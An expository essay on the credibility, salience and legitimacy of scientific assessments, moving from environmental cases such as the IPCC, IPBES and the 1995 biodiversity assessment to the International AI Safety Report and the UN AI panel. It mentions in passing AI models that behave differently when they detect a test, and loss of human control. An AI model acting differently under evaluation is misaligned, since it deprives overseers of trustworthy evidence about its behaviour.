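# Credibility, salience and legitimacy in international scientific assessments of AI

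## What the three criteria mean and why they can conflict

A scientific assessment is an organised review of existing research that experts write to inform decisions. Environmental policy has relied on reviews of the ozone layer, the climate and the loss of species since at least the 1980s, and governments have begun to commission them on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI, followed from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio heads the group of scientists who lead it. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in February 2026.

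Scholars usually use three criteria to explain why some assessments change decisions and others do not. Credibility is how scientifically sound an audience judges the evidence and arguments to be. Salience is how relevant and timely the audience finds the information for its decisions. Legitimacy is how fair, unbiased and respectful of differing interests and values the audience considers the process. Some authors write "relevance" for salience and abbreviate the set as CRELE. The criteria took shape around 2000 in the Global Environmental Assessment project, a team study based at Harvard University. Much of the argument about how to organise an assessment of AI is about which criteria to protect and how far to compromise the others.

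### Assessment, research and regulation

The experts on a scientific assessment take a question that somebody else has to decide, collect what researchers have already found, and judge how firm those findings are. Researchers, by contrast, choose questions because they are open and tractable, produce new results, and answer first to other specialists. An assessment also differs from a regulation in that nobody has to act on it. A minister may read that a chemical destroys ozone and do nothing about it. An assessment has influence only when people choose to rely on it, which is why so much of the literature concerns how people perceive assessments.

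Cash and Clark (2001) write in *From Science to Policy* that the Harvard team began by treating an assessment as a report, but soon found that this explained little. Much of the difference between effective and ineffective assessments lay in how they were made. They point out that the same text would have a different effect depending on whether it came from an independent research institute, an intergovernmental body, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace. The process also determines which questions the experts address and who counts as an expert.

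Influence is also hard to trace, because so much happens between a report and any change that follows. Cash and Clark therefore looked for effects at several points along the way. A panel on ozone trends changed how companies approached the regulation of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The 1986 Villach assessment moved the greenhouse effect from the scientific agenda to the political one. Other assessments expanded the set of policy options, identified missing research, or built communities of scientists who kept working together. An AI assessment that changes no law may still have had one of these effects.

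### Bodies that answer to both sides

Most assessments come from bodies that work between scientists and policymakers, usually called boundary organizations, a term from the political scientist David Guston. Sociologists of science have found that no fixed method or essence separates science from everything else, and that people draw the line case by case, often strategically. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, recounts studies of scientific advice to regulators which found that blurring this line could lead to more productive policy than policing it. He also recognized that scientists may start to behave like politicians without noticing, and that politicians may pass off their choices as science. A boundary organization is a way to blur the line while keeping these risks under control.

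*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three conditions for a boundary organization. First, it gives people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create products that each side can use for its own purposes. For example, a scientist can use a patent to establish priority or make money, while a politician can use it to measure what public research has yielded. Second, people from both sides take part, usually with professionals who mediate between them. Third, the organization has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

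Accountability matters most. Guston took the idea from principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task can make sure the person doing it acts honestly. A boundary organization has two principals, and either can object if it is neglected. In American agricultural extension, the public service that connects farmers with university research, the local agent answers to both farmers and scientists. An elected county committee helps set the agent's priorities and advises on hiring and firing, while the state's agricultural college employs the agent.

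The Office of Technology Assessment analysed technical questions for the US Congress. Its governing board and its clients included both Democrats and Republicans, and it stayed neutral to keep both parties content. Answering to both protected its reputation, but a Republican Congress still abolished it in 1995. Guston attributes the decision mainly to budget discipline.

The Health Effects Institute shows that an arrangement that makes science acceptable to hostile parties can also make it less salient. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry did not trust each other's research on exhaust fumes. Advocates from government and industry set up the institute, with each side contributing about $3 million, and recruited a distinguished board under Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. The sponsors approved the board's members but could not interfere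 after that. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness.

### Judgements that belong to an audience

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) give the fullest definitions of the three criteria in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They call the criteria "attributions" because each is a judgement that a particular actor makes by its own standards, rather than a property of a document.

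Credibility, in their definition, concerns scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Few decision makers can check either, so they judge credibility by whether the process seemed to let interests decide the result, whether people they regard as experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Salience depends on timing, scope and scale. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall, and a sound forecast that arrives after planting is of little use. Legitimacy depends on who took part and who did not, how the organisers made that choice, and how they produced, vetted and circulated the information. An assessment can be salient and credible to people in a developing country and still not influence them if they believe nobody considered their concerns.

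Two audiences can therefore read the same document and disagree on all three criteria. Cash and colleagues imagine a state plan for allocating groundwater. State officials find it credible because the state's best geologists did the work and peers reviewed it, but a local landowner says those geologists don't know the conditions on this land. The officials also consider the rules legitimate because the state owns the water, while the landowner considers them illegitimate because he or she had no say in them. People are also more willing to trust a source that others already trust.

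The definitions of credibility and legitimacy overlap on panel membership. Who sits on a panel is evidence about both its expertise and its fairness, so a complaint about membership may concern credibility, legitimacy or both.

### The cases behind the claims

Cash and colleagues combined a literature review, workshops for scientists and practitioners on several continents, and their own comparative research in four fields: groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding, and North Atlantic fisheries. Where they could, they compared a place where an intermediary linked scientists and users with a place that had none.

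Since the 1970s, the manager of a local water district in southwest Nebraska and the county extension agent had brokered a shared effort to model the aquifer. Farmers and state managers supplied the questions, such as what a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would do. Federal scientists did the complex modelling and kept their own peer review, and the district's technicians measured the wells. Several districts in Texas were ready to limit pumping by the late 1990s but had no close ties to university, state or federal scientists. They lacked the information to persuade their constituents, or even to tell which limits would work.

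The El Niño comparison follows the same pattern. A centre founded in 1994 for the US-affiliated Pacific islands met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, incorporated their local data, and gave them forecasts specific enough to cover rainfall on one side of an island. Southern Africa had no equivalent centre. An institute based in New York was trying to fill the gap but struggled as a foreign organisation. Farmers received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

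In conventional crop breeding, scientists kept farmers out of the trials because they feared that results they could not standardise would damage their standing. The resulting crops did not taste or store as farmers wanted. An international maize and wheat centre had begun to involve farmers, but it was too early to know the effect.

The fisheries case comes closest to a dispute over evidence. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, government assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet and had no way to include inshore fishermen's reports that their catches were falling. Cash and colleagues class the inshore complaint as mainly one of legitimacy. The collapse suggests that the excluded reports were also good evidence, and that a fairer process would have produced better science. More generally, the closer scientists work with fishery managers, the more the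 managers trust them, but outsiders may trust them less if they see the managing agency as political.

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article from the same research programme, brought the argument to a wide readership. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis communication. Nobody scored the cases on a common scale, and the places studied, such as southern Africa and the US-affiliated Pacific, differ in much besides their intermediaries. Cash and colleagues call their institutional proposals hypothesised. Their cases make a mechanism plausible and describe it in detail, but they do not show how often it operates. A later study based on more than seventy interviews, *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, disputes that these are the criteria policymakers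 use.

### Thresholds and side effects

Cash and colleagues hold that information is effective only if several audiences at once find it sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. If it falls below some minimum on any one criterion, people ignore or resist it. On this view, strength on one criterion cannot make up for falling short on another, so more peer review will not get people to read a report they find irrelevant.

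Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and that they vary between issues and over time, but they do not say where the thresholds lie. This makes the claim hard to refute, because an observer can always explain a failed assessment by supposing that it missed a threshold.

The criteria would still be manageable if an organiser could raise them one at a time. Usually a step taken for one moves the others too, and Cash and colleagues found that the movement can go either way:

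| A step to raise… | can harm… | and can help… |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, by involving decision makers | credibility, if politics seems to have tainted the science; legitimacy, if some actors object to those who joined | credibility, through local knowledge; legitimacy, through wider support |
| Credibility, by controlling who takes part | salience, by cutting users off from the choice of questions; legitimacy, by shutting people out | salience and legitimacy, if the added expertise comes from disciplines or groups previously left out |
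| Legitimacy, by including more parties | salience, by shifting the focus away from what a given user needs; credibility, if the science looks political | salience, by bringing decision makers closer to the agenda; credibility, by adding knowledge that was missing |

Whether the criteria conflict depends a lot on when people join an assessment and which parts of it they can influence. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first gathered regional groups to help set the agenda, which served salience and legitimacy, and later narrowed the work to expert analysis, which served credibility. Cash and colleagues describe this kind of boundary between experts and users as selectively permeable, because it lets in users' questions but keeps out political pressure on the answers. They admit they have found no formula for balancing the criteria.

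*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* names three functions that effective systems perform between experts and users: communication, translation and mediation. Communication has to run both ways and continue over time, so that users can state their needs before the experts have finished. Translation deals with jargon and with deeper differences over what counts as reliable evidence or a proper statement of uncertainty. For example, forecasters in southern Africa struggled to present probabilities in a form that farmers could act on. Mediation is bargaining over who decides what. In Nebraska, brokers won farmers a say in which questions were studied and left scientists in charge of the research.

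### Four tradeoffs in practice

Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) studied these tensions in practice in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*. In 2011 they held two workshops of eleven participants each and eight interviews, asking people who had worked between science and policy on biodiversity for stories of success and failure. The sample is small, and seven of the eight interviewees were scientists, so policymakers' views are less well represented. The study identified four main tradeoffs.

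The personal time tradeoff is between working on an assessment and doing one's main job. Universities reward publications, and ministries may regard long discussions of science as time away from proper work. One interviewee recalled that volunteers on the UK's national ecosystem assessment were exhausted after thirteen months of a two-year process. An assessment loses credibility if the best people stay away, and salience if policymakers do. An AI researcher who spends half a year drafting a chapter on model testing can't spend that time testing models, and the field changes a lot in half a year.

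The tradeoff between clarity and complexity is a choice between a strong, simple message and a full account of the uncertainty. A scientist who worked on the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, a UN report, said that the summary left out uncertainties about extinction rates that the scientists counted among their key findings. The summary still described clear tipping points, which made the issue concrete for delegates. However, policymakers do not always want simplicity. One interviewee said it was naive to think they cannot handle ambiguity, and that advice presented as absolute truth leaves them only able to take it or ignore it. A report that gives a single year for the arrival of human-level AI will be easier to quote but less accurate than one that sets out how widely expert estimates differ.

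The tradeoff that outsiders notice first is between speed and quality. Peer review and consultation take time, and a policymaker at one workshop said that government could not wait three years for a mid-term study. But haste can let through errors that opponents use against an assessment. This happened to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN climate body founded in 1988, whose 2007 report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Sarkki and colleagues suggest planning around known policy deadlines and sharing interim results, but warn that politicians may commit themselves to early findings that later prove weak. In AI, if a chapter on what systems can do spends a year in review, the systems it describes may no longer be in use when it is approved.

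Sarkki and colleagues call the last trade-off push versus pull. Experts can raise the issues they think matter or answer the questions governments have asked. Answering a request secures an audience, but it can confine the experts to the current policy agenda and make them appear to serve whoever asked. Governments may ignore an issue they didn't ask about, though raising it sometimes creates demand, as the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 did for the idea that nature provides services to people. Ministries might ask an AI panel about jobs when its members most want to warn them about models that behave differently when tested.

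Sarkki and colleagues think most of these conflicts can change. Money eases some of them, and others vary with the stage of policymaking. For example, describing uncertainty in full helps officials more when they are still defining a problem than when they have to implement a solution.

### The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) organised the Global Biodiversity Assessment and funded it together with the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. In November 1995 UNEP presented it to the second conference of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose national delegates were its intended readers. It ran to over 1,000 pages in thirteen chapters. More than 1,500 scientists took part, and the authors came from over 80 countries. The organisers deliberately kept the work independent of the convention to protect the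 science from the high stakes and conflicting interests there. They used thorough peer review to secure its quality.

Reviewers were generally positive, and one wrote that the book was widely accepted as the state of the art. UNEP's executive director thought it could shape the scientific agenda for a decade. But the parties to the convention largely ignored it, and one of the participating scientists said that it "sank like a lead balloon". According to Cash and Clark, it did not help shape the political agenda, countries did not use it as a source book for their own conservation work, and some governments, particularly in the developing world, were hostile to it.

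Cash and Clark explain this by four design mistakes, which correspond fairly closely to the three criteria. Ecologists found the book credible, although Cash and Clark describe it as state of the art "by western standards", and a delegate from elsewhere might have made more of that qualification. Delegates did not find it salient. It addressed questions that interested scientists, and one critic complained that it gave too much attention to matters irrelevant to policy at any level. Its global treatment also had little to do with national or local concerns about exposure to risk and the capacity to respond. Governments that had never agreed to the exercise did not consider it legitimate, and some parties refused to condone a scientific assessment from outside the convention. The organisers were intent on a written report and did little to talk with its future users. Some saw this as a lack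 of regard, and another critic said that scientists "just decided we needed this and did it".

The decision to keep away from the convention thus protected the assessment's standing with one audience and damaged it with another. Cash and Clark describe the assessment's lack of relevance as one of the drawbacks of independence.

The biodiversity assessment may instead have failed because of its circumstances. Governments had asked for the IPCC, and the main actors in the ozone talks wanted an authoritative assessment when one appeared in 1985. The parties to the biodiversity convention were deeply divided over whether science should have such a role at all, so a shorter and better-targeted report might have failed too. Cash and Clark fairly list this context among the things the organisers misjudged, but a single case cannot show whether an assessment failed because it was badly designed or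 because it was unwelcome. They were also explaining a failure that had already happened, which makes their framework look stronger than it would if they had used it to predict the failure.

Several of the people Sarkki and colleagues interviewed learned from the 1995 assessment that such work needs a mandate. Later organisers acted on this lesson. They linked the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment to a series of international treaties, and the biodiversity platform that followed, IPBES, is a fully intergovernmental body. One interviewee was inclined to count the 1995 assessment as a success because organisers had learned this from it. But governments that give a formal mandate are likely to want tighter control over the process and its results, as Sarkki and colleagues could already see in the negotiations over IPBES.

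## The case for government approval of the text

Many people who advise on new scientific panels think government officials should agree on the questions, comment on the drafts and approve the wording of the summary. They argue that governments act only on findings they helped to shape and then accepted. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) applies this argument to a new panel on antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive drugs. It draws on years of research on the IPCC and on discussions with 14 people who had worked in or studied it.

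The IPCC is the usual model, and governments became involved in it partly to be better informed and partly to keep scientists in check. In the 1980s a small expert group advised international organisations on greenhouse gases. Some US officials, particularly in the Department of Energy, did not want to leave the subject to scientists and UN bodies, and the United States insisted on an intergovernmental panel.

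### How the IPCC makes a report

In the IPCC, "the panel" means the 195 member governments, whose delegates meet twice a year. They elect a bureau of 40 experts, who lead three working groups on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. The bureau recruits scientists as authors for each report. The IPCC's rules of procedure set out what the panel, the bureau and the authors each decide (IPCC 2013).

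An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials draft an outline of chapter titles and short bullet points. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate the participants, and the bureau of the relevant working group chooses among them. Governments then decide whether to have the report and settle its outline, schedule and budget. This step mainly serves salience, because the intended readers set the questions, but it also lets them keep questions out. *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes how oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in an outline to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

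Governments, observer organisations and the bureau next propose authors. Each government's list is sent in by its focal point, the official who handles its dealings with the IPCC. The working group's bureau selects the authors and has to cover the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with experienced authors, and aim for a balance of regions and of men and women. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

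The IPCC received 2,858 nominations from 105 countries for its sixth assessment, according to *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how the IPCC chooses its authors and how they work together. Staff compared the nominees' publication records using measures such as citation counts. Choosing authors for their scientific standing helps make an assessment credible, while regional balance contributes to its legitimacy. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, said that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. But being able to nominate authors does not give every country an equal chance. When the IPCC surveyed focal points about its fourth assessment, only about half of those who replied from developing countries and former communist economies had nominated anyone, compared with more than 90% of those from developed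 countries. Only 38 of 194 countries replied, and they were probably the more engaged ones.

Governments have no part in writing the first draft. The lead authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research and may use other material if they can justify it. They must describe competing views that have significant scientific support and express uncertainty in a standard vocabulary. Their independence from governments does more for credibility than any other part of the process, although they still have to follow the outline that governments agreed on.

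The IPCC's drafts go through two rounds of review. In the first, outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment, and governments receive the draft only for information. In the second, experts and governments both have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors, who had no part in writing the chapter, help keep it balanced. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

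The expert comments help make the report credible. The government comments help make it salient, because officials can point out what they find unclear or useless, and legitimate, because every country is heard. Authors also learn from the government comments which statements will cause trouble later. De Pryck notes that some authors respond by censoring themselves, while others prepare to defend those statements.

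The summary for policymakers goes through a much stricter procedure. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for the draft, and governments comment on it twice in writing. Delegates then approve it line by line at a meeting that usually lasts a week. They edit the text with tracked changes while the authors judge whether each proposal fits the underlying chapters. If governments cannot agree on a sentence, the chair may send them to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in the corridor. For a harder dispute, the chair can set up a contact group, which may meet for several days and is led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

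A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If no compromise is possible, governments can agree to delete the sentence, or those that object can put their dissent in a footnote or in the record of the meeting. Most objectors prefer the meeting record because they do not want to be named in the summary.

Under the written rules, lead authors are only consulted, to make sure the summary matches the full report. In practice they have more power, because a change made against their will would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author on the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached an agreement the next day. Line-by-line approval makes the summary more legitimate, because any member government can object, and more salient, because most of the delegates'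 comments make the text clearer. Its effect on credibility depends on how firmly the authors resist pressure from governments.

Governments "accept" the full report, which runs to thousands of pages, without discussing it line by line. Acceptance means they agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, and the cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, which protects credibility, but they must make the chapters consistent with the approved summary and give governments a written list of the changes. A phrase that delegates negotiated can therefore lead an author to revise the underlying chapter.

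### The biodiversity version

IPBES, the biodiversity platform, adopted the main features of this model. Its member governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. IPBES thus has the mandate that the 1995 biodiversity assessment lacked.

IPBES relies more than the IPCC does on grey literature (reports that agencies and other organisations publish outside scientific journals) and on the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities. Like the inshore fishermen's reports in Newfoundland, such evidence can make an assessment both more credible and more legitimate. An AI assessment would also need evidence from outside the journals, because companies publish much of what they know about their systems in their own reports.

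IPBES is also faster than the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPBES assessment takes about three years and an IPCC cycle six to seven. Government approval can therefore work on a shorter timetable than the IPCC's, though three years is still a long time in AI.

### Why approval might commit governments

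Supporters of approval expect that a government will find it hard to dispute a sentence it has already agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved its latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". He overstated this, since governments had approved the summaries but only accepted the chapters. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's bureau, wrote more cautiously that approval sessions create a broadly shared ownership of climate knowledge, which contributes to the reports' influence.

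The argument is strongest where the governments that approve a summary later negotiate with one another on the same subject. Geden (2025) observes that delegates to the UN climate talks, which also work by consensus, do not usually question the approved summary. A delegation that wants deeper cuts in emissions can start from the agreed text without having to prove again that the planet is warming. *Politics of Approval* also traces approved sentences beyond the talks, into ministers' speeches, news coverage, and the reports of governments and campaign groups. Activists have used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

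Hughes and colleagues consider this link to negotiations essential. They want the treaty process to be accountable to the findings that governments have approved, so that a country cannot accept the science and then ignore it when negotiating.

Officials may also learn from taking part, because they have to read a draft closely to comment on it and then defend their comments in front of the authors. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention, credited the IPCC with making the agreement possible by educating government officials. Hughes and colleagues expect poorer countries to benefit most, because taking part can build expertise their governments lacked. To benefit, these countries need money for travel and help preparing for meetings, which the IPCC has had to provide through a trust fund and training.

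Much of this testimony comes from people who led the IPCC or worked closely with it, and nobody can test how the climate talks would have gone with an unapproved report. Approval also clearly does not oblige a government to act. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the meeting's record state that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report because they feared others would use it to demand stronger action.

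Their fear was reasonable, because at the same conference the European Union and a coalition of other countries cited the report when they pushed through detailed rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement. In this case approval did not persuade the reluctant governments, but it helped the willing ones, who could cite a text that their opponents had agreed to. This effect is weaker than "ownership" suggests, but independent scientists would find it hard to achieve with a report of their own.

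### Applying the model to AI

Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) after a workshop with researchers at Oxford. They recommended that the UN run an assessment in which member states negotiate the text, alongside a separate report by independent scientists. They thought the negotiation itself was valuable because officials from different countries get to know one another and become more willing to act on what they have agreed.

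Supporters of government approval argue most strongly that the UN is one of very few organisations that can get nearly every country to discuss the same text and agree on it. Universities, academies and small groups of governments can all recruit good scientists and publish a review of the evidence. If the UN ran a purely scientific process, it would give up its main advantage to do something that others can do at least as well.

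*The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, a commentary on how to organise an international scientific assessment of AI, argues that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". The climate precedent gives this some support. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* describes how scientists already concerned about warming met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. Their meetings helped to bring about the IPCC, whose purpose was to build agreement among decision-makers as well as scientists. In 1995 the IPCC reported "a discernible human influence on global climate". Scientists had raised the alarm without government approval, but a body controlled by governments turned their concern into an official position.

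Suppose a draft AI assessment says that some models behave differently when they detect a test. At an approval session, one delegation might ask how often this happens, and another might want the text to say that the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. The authors would check both points against their chapter. The final sentence might be narrower and less striking than the draft. But if the governments that approved it later negotiated a standard for testing models, none could easily dismiss the problem as speculation by foreign researchers or a rival country's companies.

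The example assumes that the later negotiation takes place. Climate delegates carry approved findings into a treaty process with regular meetings and decisions to make. AI has no equivalent treaty. Governments can discuss a report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but a discussion gives them less reason to hold one another to the report's wording. Approval would still let officials learn about the subject and get to know their counterparts. But the benefit best supported by experience in climate policy, a set of facts that negotiators no longer dispute, would be smaller until governments had something to negotiate.

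Pouget, Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of agreement is harder to reach on AI than on climate change, because AI's effects are more difficult to measure and predict and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. A supporter can reply that rival governments have the most to gain from an agreed set of facts. But these governments are also the most likely to dispute each sentence, particularly if it describes what their own companies' systems can do.

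Developing countries had a further reason to want a role for governments. Few leading AI companies are based there, so a report by independent experts could easily reflect other countries' concerns. According to Oweke, their negotiating bloc asked for a limited way for governments to guide the UN panel's administration, and for more say in nominating its experts. Oweke is more cautious than the commentary. He thinks complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers, but too much government involvement can make them less credible.

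### What supporters concede

Supporters generally admit that approval is slow. The two rounds of review take about four months, not counting the time authors need to revise their drafts. Governments also have to agree on a schedule first, and in late 2025 they again failed to do so for the IPCC's seventh assessment. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on environmental negotiations, many governments wanted the main reports finished in time for 2028, when countries are due to review progress under the Paris Agreement. Others wanted more time to review the drafts before approving them. Both sides said they were defending the interests of developing countries. The panel agreed only on a measure that let work continue in 2026.

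Here, steps meant to secure legitimacy threaten salience. Officials in a small ministry need time to read a long technical draft and consult their own experts. Their approval means little without that time, but allowing it may delay the report until after the decision it was supposed to inform.

Approval also takes considerable resources, and larger delegations have an advantage. When contact groups and huddles meet at the same time, a country with two delegates cannot follow them all. De Pryck finds that a small group of countries generally dominates the discussions. A government may therefore have little influence on the text it approves, even though it has a formal right to object to every line.

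Supporters also accept that governments will bargain over the text. Hughes and colleagues say that a close link to negotiations brings politics into the assessment. They point to safeguards such as conflict-of-interest rules, a procedure for correcting errors, and the principle that the IPCC describes policy options without recommending any. These safeguards help, but a delegation can still oppose an accurate sentence because it would weaken that country's position elsewhere. How far such bargaining distorts the findings is a separate question. Supporters need only show that the political backing is worth some loss of detail.

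### Approval without unanimity

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to keep the political benefits of approval with fewer of its drawbacks. They made their proposal while the UN was still deciding how to set up its panel. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to governments or industry would write a report every year, drawing on four working groups. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms, and the council would approve the choice of experts and the final text. It would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority.

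The voting rule favours the experts, whose draft stands unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, vote to change a passage. A state that objects without enough support can add a footnote but cannot hold up the sentence, whereas a determined government can in the IPCC. Morse and colleagues think this would let governments intervene on matters of broad concern and still allow a report every year. They point out that elected councils of states already oversee technical work on civil aviation and nuclear safety.

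The proposal would make it much harder for one country to block or weaken a finding. But the two-thirds rule also applies to the report as a whole, so 14 states voting together could deny it approval. Much of the IPCC's authority comes from every member government having had the chance to object and letting the text pass. Under this plan, about 150 UN members would have no vote on a given report. A council member that lost a vote and added a footnote would have no reason to feel bound by the sentence it opposed. Morse and colleagues recommend that the leading AI countries always have seats, which would at least include the most important governments. If one of them was outvoted on a finding about its own companies, the report would come out on time but without the agreement that approval was meant to secure.

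## The case for leaving the text to independent scientists

Under Morse and colleagues' plan, two-thirds of an elected council could still change what the scientists had written. Others think an AI assessment needs authors whom no government can overrule, alone or by vote. Their main example is the International AI Safety Report. In its interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

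The argument starts from the differences between AI and climate change. AI researchers still disagree about basic matters, such as how fast the systems will improve and whether people could lose control of them, so a delegation could find a respected expert to support almost any wording it wanted. Findings about AI also have immediate commercial and strategic value. A finding that a certain kind of model helps attackers break into computer networks may affect a company's sales and reveal something about a country's capabilities, which gives that country's government a motive to soften the text.

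Governments also change their priorities faster than the science changes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts two speeches by American vice presidents. In 2023 Kamala Harris told the Bletchley summit that the priority was to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 J.D. Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." If the report had needed American approval, it would have had to satisfy two administrations with opposite priorities in less than a year and a half.

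### From Bletchley to the second edition

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed in November 2023 to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the IPCC as an inspiration. The new report adopted the IPCC's use of experts nominated by many countries and its rule against recommending policies, but not its practice of government approval.

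Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, which took about six months and came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 and came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Between the full editions, the team issued two shorter updates, beginning with the *First Key Update* (2025).

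Each edition covers what general-purpose AI systems (those that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what risks they pose and how people can reduce those risks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that recommended a negotiated UN assessment still credited the British-led project with accomplishing "a great deal in a short time".

### Who decides what

The rules for the first report are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures. Together with the later editions' own descriptions of their process, they divide the work as follows:

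| Role | Who fills it | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio, whom the UK government commissioned | Decides the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording |
| Writing team | Researchers whom the chair appoints | Drafts the chapters and decides how to respond to comments |
| Senior advisers | Prominent researchers whom the chair appoints | Advise the writers and review drafts |
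| Expert Advisory Panel | One nominee from each participating government, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comments on drafts, but cannot change or block them |
| Outside reviewers | Subject specialists, civil society groups and companies | Comment on drafts |
| Secretariat | Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | Organises the work, collects comments and advises the chair |

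Governments comment through the advisory panel. Under the 2024 procedures, it meets at least twice while the writers are working on a report. The chair and secretariat try to get its members to agree, and if they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a nearly final draft, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A panel member cannot block a sentence, as an IPCC delegation can. The 2026 edition describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

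The nominees are not all independent scientists. For the 2025 edition, Brazil and Chile chose academics, Japan chose a Sony executive, the United States chose an official from its Department of Commerce, and the United Arab Emirates chose an official from its prime minister's office. Some of the panel's comments therefore probably reflect official concerns. The UK government also states in its list of members that it expects them to promote the findings in their own countries. Their promotion could give the report some of the official support that an approval session provides, but it does not commit their governments to the report.

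Ministers can also state their views in the forewords. British and French ministers introduced the 2025 edition, and British and Indian ministers introduced the 2026 one. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to call for fair access to computing power and data. Because he signed it, readers can see that this is a government's position, which they could not tell if delegates had negotiated the same sentence into a chapter.

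Independence from governments leaves Bengio with a lot of power. The full editions describe the writers as jointly having "full discretion" over the content, but the procedures for the first report gave him the final say. He has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems. He also co-chairs the UN panel, which quoted him as co-chair in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A reader who thinks Bengio exaggerates the danger may not find the report credible even though governments kept out of it.

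The choice of contributors partly answers this worry. The 2025 and 2026 editions both list Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer, two Princeton researchers who argue that AI is a more ordinary technology than many of their colleagues believe. But while the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and its replies, the report's procedures do not require the team to do so, and a sceptical reader therefore has no guaranteed way to check how the writers dealt with an objection.

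The British government also keeps some informal influence. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked at its AI Security Institute. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat advises the chair on which writers to appoint and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. That advice can make a report more salient, and the chair can reject it, but no other government has staff so close to the drafting.

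### Reporting disagreement

The 2024 principles require the writers to state clearly where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. The writers may use sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. According to Bommasani, who has helped write every edition, the writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it discusses its methods, its limitations and opposing views.

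In its conclusion, the interim report lists large-scale unemployment, terrorism that uses AI and the loss of human control among the worst possible outcomes, and states that experts disagree about how likely these are and when they might happen. The 2025 contributors wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major".

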